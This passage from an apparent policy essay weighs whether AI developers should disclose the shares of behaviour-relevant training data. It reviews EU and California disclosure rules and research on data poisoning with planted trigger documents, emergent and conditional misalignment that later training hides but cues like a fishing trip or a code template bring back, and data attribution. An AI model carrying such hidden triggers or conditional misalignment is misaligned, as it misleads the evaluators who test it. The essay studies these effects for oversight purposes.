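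In the mock report above, the smallest effective share is 0.003% of 15 trillion tokens, or 450 million tokens. The planted documents came to about 420,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of that. No developer would report a category that small, and a developer that had noticed the documents would have deleted them.

This result shows that a tiny percentage does not prove safety, but not that a few hundred ordinary manifestos or robot stories would have a comparable effect. The planted documents all trained the model to give one unusual but harmless response, such as gibberish, to one trigger. A general tendency to deceive or flatter may take far more text to change, and Tice and colleagues used billions of tokens to shift one. Researchers don't yet know whether such tendencies depend on the number of documents or on their share of the training data. Until they do, a report should give both,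 which requires no extra work from the developer.

### More can be better

The 4chan experiment described earlier suggests that it would be a mistake to read a category report as a list of contaminants, because some toxic text in pretraining made the model less toxic after post-training. Li and colleagues got a similar result with *steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. Under weak steering, the toxicity score was 16 for the model with 10% 4chan data and 36 for the clean one, with almost no loss of general language ability. The model with 4chan data was also somewhat harder to attack under strong steering. An automated attack drew harmful answers from it 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model. Without steering, the attack worked on both about four times in five.

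An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), reports part of the reason. Filtering toxic text out of a corpus made the resulting model less likely to produce such text but also slightly worse at recognising it. When the filter removed about 9% of the data, one measure of toxic output fell from 44.4 to 39.9, while scores for recognising toxicity fell by about 1% on average.

A higher share of bad text does not always mean a worse model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the benefit grew as the share rose, up to a point, and then shrank. Someone who knew that curve could have predicted a good deal from the percentage. But nobody has such curves for other categories or for large models, and a reader without one is likely to assume the relationship is linear.

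### What post-training hides

These complications would matter less if later training reliably determined a model's final behaviour. Wang and colleagues' results make misalignment look easy to repair. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

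Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether fixes like this remove the problem or hide it. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do on a boring road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip.

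Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger gap. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. But with an added instruction to write the answer inside a Python template, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The overall rate rose with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some individual questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

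Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the template fell to 0.41%, which is small but still about ten times its rate without the template. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time after training on the seemingly harmless control data about teaching a class, if the test question also mentioned a class. GPT-4o hardly ever did.

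All of this concerns fine-tuning. The best evidence on pretraining still comes from Tice and colleagues, who found effects that post-training weakened and in one case reversed. Neither the fine-tuning nor the pretraining evidence supports predicting a finished model's average behaviour from the share of each category in its pretraining corpus. A prediction would also require the post-training data and would have to specify the situations it applied to.

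### Tracing behaviour back to documents

A developer could also work in the other direction, starting from something the model did and looking for the text responsible. *Training data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. A common version uses this formula:

influence of an example = −(gradient of the behaviour)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on the example)

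A gradient lists how much a quantity changes when each parameter changes slightly. The loss is the model's prediction error, and H, the Hessian, describes how the loss on the whole dataset curves as the parameters change. The result estimates how much the behaviour would change if the example counted for slightly more in training. Calculating H exactly for a language model would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

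Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested such estimates by using them to choose which examples to remove, then retraining the model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice made almost no difference. Removing the fifth scored as most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth scored as least influential raised it to almost 55%. An ordinary harmfulness classifier was much less useful for choosing what to remove.

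Category shares can also mislead because examples in the same category can affect a model differently. Here, every example belonged to one narrow category, yet a developer could have cut that category by 20% and made the model better, worse or no different, depending on which examples it removed. The examples that mattered most also varied from one model to another, so a developer cannot rely on publishing a standard list of dangerous documents.

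Vetter and colleagues tried to trace emergent misalignment to pretraining. They identified features, patterns in a model's internal activity, that made the model misaligned when strengthened. They then searched a million web pages from Olmo 3's training data for the text that activated these features most, and found many stories and character descriptions involving villains, manipulation and domination. This gives some support to the idea that models learn from fiction the characters they later adopt. But features linked to sarcasm were activated by pages on all sorts of subjects. For some features, no single topic made up more than 10% of the strongest matches, so sorting pages by topic would miss this kind of influence.

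The pages also had little effect when the researchers fine-tuned models on them directly. Training on the human-written text, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and that model was incoherent nearly a third of the time. Training on question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same material produced up to 10.4%, with much less incoherence, compared with 4% for pairs based on random pages. The researchers did not have the models' real pretraining data, so they used Olmo 3's instead. They also did not test whether the pages had created the features.

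Attribution is not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute about what caused an incident. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods on seven models and finds that methods built on different principles mostly disagree about which documents mattered. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive value of attribution is explanation, and that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next. Most of these methods also require the training data itself, which outsiders seldom have. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a partial workaround, which uses the changes in a model's parameters to identify traits it picked up subliminally, without access to the data that caused them.

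### Using a report to direct tests

Supporters of disclosure can concede nearly all of this and reply that a report only has to help evaluators decide what to test. The model trained on the poisonous fish recipes would have passed a standard set of questions, but an evaluator who knew about the recipes would have thought to ask about seafood. Targeted tests can also correct a reader's wrong guess. Someone who saw 10% 4chan text in a report might expect an abusive model, but a toxicity test after post-training would show otherwise.

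Knowing about suspect data can also justify closer inspection. Wang and colleagues' ordinary tests found no misalignment when only 5% of a fine-tuning dataset was malicious, but an internal feature they call the "toxic persona" was already clearly more active. Models trained on datasets with a larger malicious share did misbehave. An evaluator who knew about the 5% would have had reason to ask the developer to measure that feature.

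The answer is only partly convincing, because the percentage would have helped little in these examples. An evaluator who read "Recipes, 6,000 examples" would not have thought to ask about fishing. The cue that exposed the insecure-code models was formatting, which an evaluator would learn from reading some of the data. A narrow category definition and a few sample documents would therefore help an evaluator more than a precise percentage. The researchers also knew what to look for because they had planted the bad data themselves. Real evaluators don't have that advantage, and a commercial corpus contains countless possible cues. None of these experiments compared evaluators who had a category report with evaluators who did not, though such a study would be fairly cheap to run.

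Testers with limited time may also skip the categories that look small. The report would not show poisoned documents or subliminal traits, and some of the misalignment in these experiments came from data that looked ordinary. A low figure is therefore a poor reason to drop a test, though a high or surprising figure is still a good reason to add one.

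## How could the categories be defined and measured?

A developer could produce most of a category report with tools it already uses to clean and mix its data. It would define each category, label a sample of documents by hand, and train a *classifier*, a program that sorts text, on those labels. It would then run the classifier over the whole corpus, correct the total for the classifier's mistakes, and publish a range. The computing is affordable. The harder tasks are deciding where a category ends and measuring one that makes up a fraction of a percent of the data.

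### Existing taxonomies

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built WebOrganizer, which assigns each web page one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. They started from web directories and advertising categories, had a large language model sort sample pages, and rewrote the definitions it had trouble applying. For instance, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models could not reliably tell them apart. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens, product pages 11.5% and creative writing 1.9%.

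None of the 48 categories covers AI, manipulation or extremism, because the team wanted a small number of broad categories and folded rarer subjects into larger ones. The creative-writing figure suggests a rough ceiling of 2% for fiction about AI in ordinary web text, though the actual share is probably far lower. Developers may add books separately, which could raise the ceiling.

The closest available estimate of how much text is about AI is the 9.30% that Tice and colleagues filtered out, but it is a poor one. They designed their blocklist to catch all 230 of their hand-labelled examples of machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people while removing less than 10% of the data, so the result fell just under a limit they had chosen. The list flagged any document containing a term such as "OpenAI" or "transformer", which presumably included some pages about electrical equipment.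 It also flagged any document with both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous" anywhere in the text. One flagged document was mostly a podcast host's advertisement for a networking course. The true share is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

### Boundary cases

Documents are hardest to classify when they share most of their words with documents that have the opposite purpose. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a middle label. Pages that promote harm are "toxic", pages that report on harm or study it are "topical", and all others are "safe". The paper applies these labels to a million pages from each of three web corpora. In the FineWeb sample, 0.3% of pages were toxic for hate and violence, and 3.5% were topical. A developer could honestly report the share of pages in this category as either 0.3% or 3.8%, depending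 on whether it counts topical pages, such as a history of race riots.

Scholarship that quotes extremist texts is hard to classify automatically even when the category is clearly defined. Mendu and colleagues' best tool, a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, found 61% of the toxic hate and violence pages in their test set, and 73% of the pages it flagged were correctly labelled. Many of the errors were pages that only reported someone else's hateful statements. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes the same problem with posts that repeat a hateful claim to rebut it, often without quotation marks.

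Labelling passages instead of whole documents would help. If a 300-page history quotes two pages of a manifesto, the developer could count those two pages as quoted material. Leaving them out of the count would be a mistake, because the model still learns to predict the manifesto's words, although with the historian's comments around them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes classifiers that label individual tokens using a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

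A manipulation manual and a guide to resisting manipulation may list identical techniques. The best test is probably whether the text teaches the reader to use a technique, such as making a customer feel indebted, or to notice when a salesman is using it. Some texts do both, such as a con artist's memoir or a security course in which staff write practice scam emails. Worked examples are more useful here than a longer definition. Wettig and colleagues gave their labelling model five difficult pages, each with an explanation of which category to choose and why. A developer could publish a similar set, which would also show outsiders how it classifies difficult texts.

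A novel about a hostile AI is easy to tell from a safety paper about one, but whether the difference affects a model's behaviour is unclear. The developer could therefore record separately whether each text is about AI, whether it is fiction and how any AI in it behaves. Readers could then total the text with whichever combination of these features later research finds relevant.

Even "fiction" needs a definition. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) sorts 573,000 chatbot conversations by whether the user wanted fiction, which it defines as anything "not grounded in real-world facts". A search for words such as "story" and "script" matched 35% of the conversations, and a language model classified 34% as fiction. These figures may be close only because the keyword search's errors cancelled out, since it can match programming requests that mention a "script" and miss stories that use none of the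 chosen words.

### Labelling and classifying

People can label hundreds or thousands of documents. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 pages independently, then discuss their disagreements. Their agreement score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Developers should publish their own agreement scores, because a category that trained reviewers can't agree on will still be imprecise when a machine applies it.

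A large model can extend the labels to many more documents, and a small model can learn from those and label the rest. WebOrganizer used one Llama model to label a million pages and a much larger one to label 80,000, then trained classifiers with 140 million parameters on both sets. On pages where the larger Llama model was confident, the classifiers agreed with it on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats, but agreement was only 80.5% for the worst format. The larger model also changed 2–3% of its own answers when the choices and examples were reordered. Errors of this size hardly matter for a common category such as personal blogs, but they could outnumber the correct labels in a category that makes up 0.3% of the corpus.

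*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) shows that labelling at full scale is feasible. Its developers used a model with 500 million parameters to label 23.6 billion documents, or 24 trillion tokens, in about 90,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Tice and colleagues paid roughly $1.75 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the labelling would cost about $160,000, which is small compared with the cost of a leading model.

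Better classifiers need more compute. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) estimates that running a classifier with 8 billion parameters over the developers' whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developers used lighter filters to select documents for the classifier, which kept about 95% of the relevant ones with less than a tenth of the compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which any document with at least two terms from a blocklist goes to a trained classifier.

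Anthropic has already scanned its pretraining corpus for harmful text. Its best classifier, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 on a measure that combines how much of the harmful text it found with how often the text it flagged was harmful. Running this classifier on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Anthropic used a small model that scored 0.94. Both scores come from synthetic test documents, and real web pages may be harder to classify.

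### Correcting for the classifier's errors

The share of text that a classifier flags is not the share that belongs to the category. Two error measures connect them. The *detection rate* is the fraction of the category's text that the classifier flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the fraction of all other text that it flags by mistake. The flagged share is the sum of the correct and mistaken flags:

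flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The true share is then (0.5% − 0.2%) ÷ (90% − 0.2%), or about 0.33%, which is 33 billion tokens. If the false-positive rate is 0.4%, the estimate falls by two thirds, to about 0.11%, or 11 billion tokens. The detection rate matters much less. With the false-positive rate at 0.2%, any detection rate from 80% to 100% gives an estimate between 0.30% and 0.38%.

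Content moderators have the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of what is flagged is a mistake. Pinterest's team therefore focuses on reducing false positives, even though its labelling model already makes few.

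To use the formula, a developer must estimate the false-positive rate by checking documents that don't belong to the category. The table continues the first example, assuming that the true false-positive rate is 0.2% and that the other two inputs are exact.

| Documents checked | False positives found | 95% range for the false-positive rate | Resulting range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
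| 1,000 | 2 | 0.02–0.72% | 0–0.53% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.12–0.31% | 0.21–0.42% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.17–0.23% | 0.30–0.36% |

An early study of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives the researchers' revised estimate as 1.2% of residents, before weighting for demographics, while one reanalysis put the range at 0–2.1%. The test's false-positive rate could plausibly have been from 0.2% to 1.2%.

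If the flagged share is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes setting such results to zero. In a category report, such a zero would mean that the text was too rare for the classifier to measure, and the developer should say so.

The error rates must also come from documents like the ones being measured. Mendu and colleagues' test set had 43 pages that were toxic for hate and violence and about 450 that were not. Their prompt's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about ten of the 450, or about 2%. But the same prompt labelled only 0.3% of FineWeb as toxic in this way, so with a 2% error rate the formula would give a negative share of toxic pages. They chose test pages with many difficult cases, which are scarce on the ordinary web. Pinterest avoids this problem by checking its labels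 on items drawn from the same sample it uses for the measurement.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is a careful estimate of how much of the web contains AI-written text. The researchers ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. One detector caught only 15% of the AI-written text in a multilingual test, so they used it only on pages with English text. They allowed the detectors' error rates to vary by language, and allowed false-positive rates to vary by page length and type of site as well. To help estimate false positives, they used pages from before 2022, when very little web text was AI-written. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 (range 22.9–24.4%) contained text that AI had written or edited.

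Pew Research Center studied the same subject with a simpler design, taking 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots. According to Visokay and colleagues, Pew reported the share of pages that one detector flagged, without correcting for the detector's errors. A sample of 10,000 is ample for measuring something found on a quarter of pages, but it would contain only about 33 examples of a category with a true share of 0.33%.

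### How precise a rule could be

Reviewers can get a better estimate for the same effort by focusing on documents the classifier flagged. In the first example, 60% of the flagged text belongs to the category. Checking 1,000 flagged documents would estimate that share to within about three percentage points, while a random sample would need 200,000 documents to include as many flagged ones. The developer would still have to look for what the classifier missed, about one unflagged document in 3,000. Dobi and colleagues make such searches easier by sampling more heavily from posts that another model rates as risky. They weight each post based on its chance of selection, so that oversampling risky posts doesn't inflate the total.

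The same method works for much rarer text, up to a point. The extremist texts in the mock entry had a raw share of 0.005%, or 500 million tokens. A classifier with the error rates above would flag 450 million of those tokens and 20 billion tokens of other text. Among 1,000 flagged documents of similar length, reviewers would find about 22 real examples, which implies a true share between 0.003% and 0.008%. But if they wrongly accepted ten of the other documents, the estimate would rise by almost half. For text this rare, disagreements between reviewers limit the precision of the estimate more than the classifier does.

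For categories above 0.1% of the corpus, a rule could therefore reasonably require a range whose upper end is no more than about twice its lower end. For rarer categories, it could require a broad band, such as 0.001–0.01%, or an upper limit. More decimal places would mostly add false precision. The developer should also state its definition, the number of documents it checked and the error rates it found. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises the common practice, in the related field of evaluations judged by language models, of publishing one uncorrected figure without a range.

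### Counting repetition

These calculations give the raw share, which doesn't account for repetition during training. Suppose a category has a raw share of 0.3%, and the developer trains on it five times and on everything else once. In a corpus of 10 trillion distinct tokens, the category supplies 30 billion distinct tokens and 150 billion training tokens. The repetition increases the total to 10.12 trillion training tokens, so the category's effective share is 150 billion ÷ 10.12 trillion, or about 1.5%. Repetition also widens the uncertainty. If the raw share could be between 0.21% and 0.42%, the effective share could be between about 1.0% and 2.1%.

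Developers have to measure each category's share after filtering the data, because filtering can raise or lower it. In Wettig and colleagues' corpus, one popular quality filter raised the share of creative writing from 1.9% to 5.4%, and another cut it to 1.3%.

Some developers already publish the necessary records. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists how much of each midtraining source the team used and what share of the mixture that amount made up. In the largest mixture, the team used its Wikipedia and mathematics data four times. With such records, a developer can calculate both the raw and effective shares from one labelled sample. Pinterest weights each post by its number of views. A developer could similarly weight each document by its length to get the raw share, and by its length times the number of passes to get the effective share.

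### Synthetic text and post-training

A developer can directly count the synthetic text it made. This text needs its own entry, separate from other text about AI, because Tice and colleagues found that a small amount written for a purpose can affect a model's behaviour more than a much larger amount of ordinary text.

Web crawls also pick up unlabelled synthetic text, as the 24% estimate shows. Developers can only estimate how much, and should keep this figure separate from the one for synthetic text they generated themselves.

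Developers should also calculate each category's share separately for each training stage. The 3 million tokens of ethical advice used to train Claude Sonnet 4 would make up only 0.00002% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Post-training datasets are small enough for a large model to label every example, which removes the sampling error. The categories for these datasets should describe what the assistant does, such as deceiving or flattering the user, as well as the subject of the conversation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so there is no fixed text to classify. The developer would instead have to describe the tasks and what the grader rewarded.

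### Revising the list

Any list of categories written now will need changing, because there is little evidence behind it. Manipulation manuals, for example, are included only provisionally. If stories about hostile AI turned out to have no effect of their own, there would be little reason to report them separately. If only stories in which the AI succeeds had an effect, the category should be split.

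Developers already revise their data categories while building a model. *Olmix* (2026) describes a team that starts with 24 groups of data, adds programming languages and other sources, revises a collection of PDFs, drops a mathematics source and then divides the PDFs into smaller groups. A published list of categories would therefore need version numbers. For one reporting period after a change, developers should give figures under both the old and new definitions, or readers could mistake a new definition for a change in the data.

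Old figures may need correcting too. When Pinterest's team confirms that its labelling model has drifted, it estimates the error rates again and recalculates the figures for the affected days. A developer that kept its labelled sample could do the same for models it has already released.

General-purpose labels make the categories easier to revise. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to record 18 properties of each document, including its purpose, audience and safety, and released more than three billion sets of labels for major pretraining corpora. A developer with labels like these could assemble some new categories by searching the labels. It would still need a new classifier for something as specific as fiction in which an AI deceives its makers, but it could use the labels to choose which documents to check first.

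## What do existing rules require?

None of the main rules on training data requires a developer to report how much of its data belongs to a behaviour-relevant category, though some come close. The European Union and California make developers publish descriptions of their data, and a Chinese standard limits what the data may contain. The rules can be compared by applying each to the developer in the mock entry. That developer trained its model three times on 20 billion tokens of fiction about AI, added a billion tokens of synthetic stories about well-behaved AIs, kept manipulation manuals in the data and removed most of the extremist texts.

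### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including free and open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act leaves the form of the summary to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary as a questionnaire about the model, its data sources and how the provider processed the data.

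Providers first report the size of the data in each *modality*, such as text, images or video. For text, they tick one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom, so Olmo 3, with nearly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, would fall in the same band as a model trained on roughly ten thousand books. Providers measure the data after filtering but before training, so the figure does not count data again when it is repeated in training.

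Along with the size, providers give a general description of the "types of content". The Commission's examples for text are fiction and non-fiction, scientific text, press publications, legal and official documents, social media comments and source code. Our imaginary developer could properly answer "fiction and non-fiction". "Fiction" would cover its robot stories along with every romance and western, and "non-fiction" would cover the manipulation manuals. Providers do not have to give a percentage for any of these types.

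Most of the questionnaire concerns sources, and the detail required depends on how public the source is. Providers must name and link to every "large" public dataset, one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used in that modality. This field is the most useful for outsiders who want to measure a category, because they can download the dataset and run a classifier on it. But their result would describe the dataset before the provider filtered it, and Olmo 3's team kept only about 4% of the Common Crawl documents it started with. A provider that used only part of a dataset indicates its "general approach" to choosing that part.

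The 3% threshold also does not account for repetition. A provider would probably not have to name a source as small as Olmo 3's FineMath pages, even though their share of the pretraining mixture was about seven times their share of the pool.

For text licensed from rightsholders, a provider only ticks "Yes" and the modality. In the notice, the European Commission justifies this on the grounds that the rightsholders, as parties to the deal, already know about it. That makes sense if the purpose is to protect their rights, but other readers learn nothing about the text. A developer that licensed a science fiction publisher's whole back catalogue would tick "Yes" and "Text". It would name other private datasets only if their use was publicly known, and otherwise describe them in general terms.

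Providers disclose more about what they scraped from the web themselves. They name their crawlers, give the dates of collection, describe the kinds of site and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A domain name can reveal a category if the site has only one subject, such as amateur science fiction, but it reveals much less about a general forum. Providers do not state how much text came from each site. The list also omits small sites, probably including many extremist sites and seduction coaches' blogs. A researcher could crawl the listed domains again and classify the pages, but would not know which pages the provider had kept or how often it had used them.

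A provider that trained on another model's output must disclose this and name the model if it is on the market. It must also give some information about unreleased models. Providers also name any existing general-purpose model that they modified to make the new one. These disclosures would help anyone worried about subliminal learning, which works best between models with the same base. But providers do not report the amount or subject of the synthetic text. The entry for the billion tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs would be "Yes", "Text" and the name of the model that wrote them, the same as for a billion tokens of algebra problems.

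The summary covers every stage of training, including post-training, but providers do not have to separate the stages, so six thousand bad answers about car maintenance would be hard to spot. They would be easier to spot if another company had used them to modify a finished model and had changed it enough to become its provider, because that company would publish its own summary, covering only the data it added.

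The field that comes closest to covering behaviour-relevant data is the one on illegal content. Providers describe in general terms how they kept such content out of the data, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. The Commission singles out child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. Our developer could write that it had used a classifier to remove terrorist propaganda, but it would not have to report how much it removed or how much was left. The field also does not cover text that a provider selected or dropped for other reasons, such as to make the model more capable. Fiction about AI, most manipulation manuals and much extremist writing are legal, so they fall outside the field.

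### The mismatch between the summary's aims and its contents

The European Commission deliberately left the composition of training data out of the questionnaire. Point 22 of the notice lets providers keep "the exact mix and composition" of their sources to themselves. Yet in point 11 the Commission hopes the summary will help academics evaluate a model's limitations and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". A researcher who wants to know whether text about AI makes models more deceptive needs the composition more than anything in the questionnaire.

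In point 18 of its notice, the Commission asks for specific details only where people need them to exercise a right under EU law. It otherwise protects commercially sensitive information, including how providers curate their data. This works well for copyright, since an author has to know that a company copied her site before she can act. The notice also cites the freedom of science, but it is harder to argue that this freedom entitles anyone to a particular number.

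The Commission could change the template without new legislation and plans to review it where necessary. A recital, which guides interpretation of the Act, limits what the Commission could require. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. A few rounded shares would arguably meet that description, while a full list of sources and weights would not. Providers can already volunteer such figures in the template's optional boxes.

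### What EU regulators can demand in confidence

Providers also have to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, includes the list of contents in Annex XI. On data, providers must record:

- its type and provenance
- how they obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it
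- the number of data points, "their scope and main characteristics"
- how they checked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases.

They must also explain their key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for.

Annex XI goes well beyond the public summary. Our developer would probably have to explain why it repeated the fiction and how it filtered the extremist texts. It might also have to give the share of fiction about AI, if that counts as a "main characteristic" of the data. But Annex XI does not mention categories of this kind, and a developer that had never measured the share could reasonably leave it out. Bias is the only effect on behaviour that the Annex links to data.

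Some providers of open-source models do not have to keep this documentation. The exemption does not cover models that pose *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that build products on someone else's model receive a less detailed version under Annex XII, which covers the type of data, where it came from and how the provider curated it. A company choosing between two models for a children's tutoring service would therefore have no right to learn which one was trained on more manuals about manipulating people.

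Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which includes a form for documenting the items listed in Annex XI. A separate chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, covers dispositions under the term "propensities". Companies that sign this chapter consider propensities such as misalignment with human intent as possible sources of risk, and describe the model's propensities and training data in a report to the AI Office.

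One example of a safety measure in the Code is filtering out training data that might cause undesirable propensities. No other rule discussed here connects training data to propensities so directly. But companies can meet their commitments in other ways, and the Code does not define categories of text or set a method for measuring them.

The AI Office has strong powers to obtain more information. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, the Commission, acting through the Office, can request the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It can also test the model, with access to source code if necessary, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Providers can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

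If a model poses systemic risk, the Office could reasonably argue that it can demand a category's share of the training data. The provider must assess such risks "including their sources", and training data is a plausible source. It is less clear whether the Office could make a provider measure something it had never counted. The provision on information requests does not specify whether a provider must produce new measurements, and the power to run evaluations concerns the model, with no mention of the corpus. Whatever the Office obtained would normally stay confidential, so outside researchers would not benefit.

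The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left these duties in place. None of the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) affects the training-data summary. The EU postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in regulated products, but the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

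Two of the changes relate indirectly to training-data disclosure. The AI Office gained exclusive authority to supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with clearer powers to inspect remotely and on site. Developers also gained a broader legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, though Orrick notes that this does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

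### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 is broader than the EU's rules in one respect, because it covers almost any generative AI offered to the public, not only general-purpose models. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (State of California, 2024) defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies such a system, including a state or local agency. The law applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, free or paid, and developers must post new documentation before each substantial modification.

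Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, therefore urge companies that fine-tune models to check whether they are developers under the law. Covering fine-tuning is useful for disclosing data that shapes behaviour, since the experiments on emergent misalignment involved training a finished model on a few thousand more examples. A company that offered such a model to the public would have to describe those examples.

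Systems are exempt if their sole purpose is security and integrity or operating aircraft in US airspace, or if they were developed for national security or defence and are available only to a federal entity.

The current list of topics is in State of California's *California § 3111*; the legislature adjusted its wording in 2025 without changing the substance. Seven of the twelve topics concern origin or legal status. Developers state the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, and whether they include protected works, personal information or aggregate consumer information. They also give the period in which the data was collected and the dates when they first used it. The other five topics could reveal something about the text itself:

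| Topic | What the imaginary developer could write |
|---|---|
| Number of data points, in general ranges if preferred | "More than a trillion tokens" |
| Types of data points | "Web pages, books and code" |
| How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | "They teach the model language and general knowledge" |
| Any cleaning, processing or modification, and its purpose | "We removed harmful content to make the model safer" |
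| Whether it used synthetic data | "Yes" |

Two of these topics require developers to explain why they did something, which the EU's public summary hardly does. The law ties these explanations to the system's intended purpose, so a developer that added stories about well-behaved AIs to make its model behave well could say so, or could just write "to improve the assistant's responses". Stating the purpose of synthetic data is expressly optional. The law also defines synthetic data narrowly, as artificial data that is made from "seed data" and shares some of its statistical characteristics. A developer could argue that stories written by a model from a one-line instruction don't meet this definition.

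Under the topic on types of data points, developers describe the "general characteristics" of unlabelled datasets and the types of labels used in labelled ones. Read literally, the rule for labelled datasets would cover a corpus that a developer had sorted by subject or toxicity with the classifiers described in the previous section. If one label was "fiction about AI", the public would learn that the developer had looked for such fiction, but not how much it found. The legislators may not have had this kind of label in mind. The rule also gives developers that want to disclose little a small reason not to keep such labels.

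The law's purpose was broader than copyright. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis of the bill that the lack of transparency "hamstrings" efforts to identify and address many of the problems AI raises. But the legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to the law firm ECJ, an earlier version required a "description of each dataset", which became a "high-level summary of the datasets". The firm notes that some developers may now claim that one collective summary is enough, but says this reading arguably conflicts with the law's text and purpose. If developers did follow that reading, readers would learn little from the seven topics on origin about any single dataset, let alone about a category of text spread across several.

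California's AB 2013 does not define "high-level". Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law also has no compliance mechanism and no provisions to protect trade secrets. The law sets no penalty. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects any enforcement to go through the state's Unfair Competition Law, probably at the attorney general's discretion. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to challenge AB 2013 on trade-secret and free-speech grounds.

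### China's limits on content

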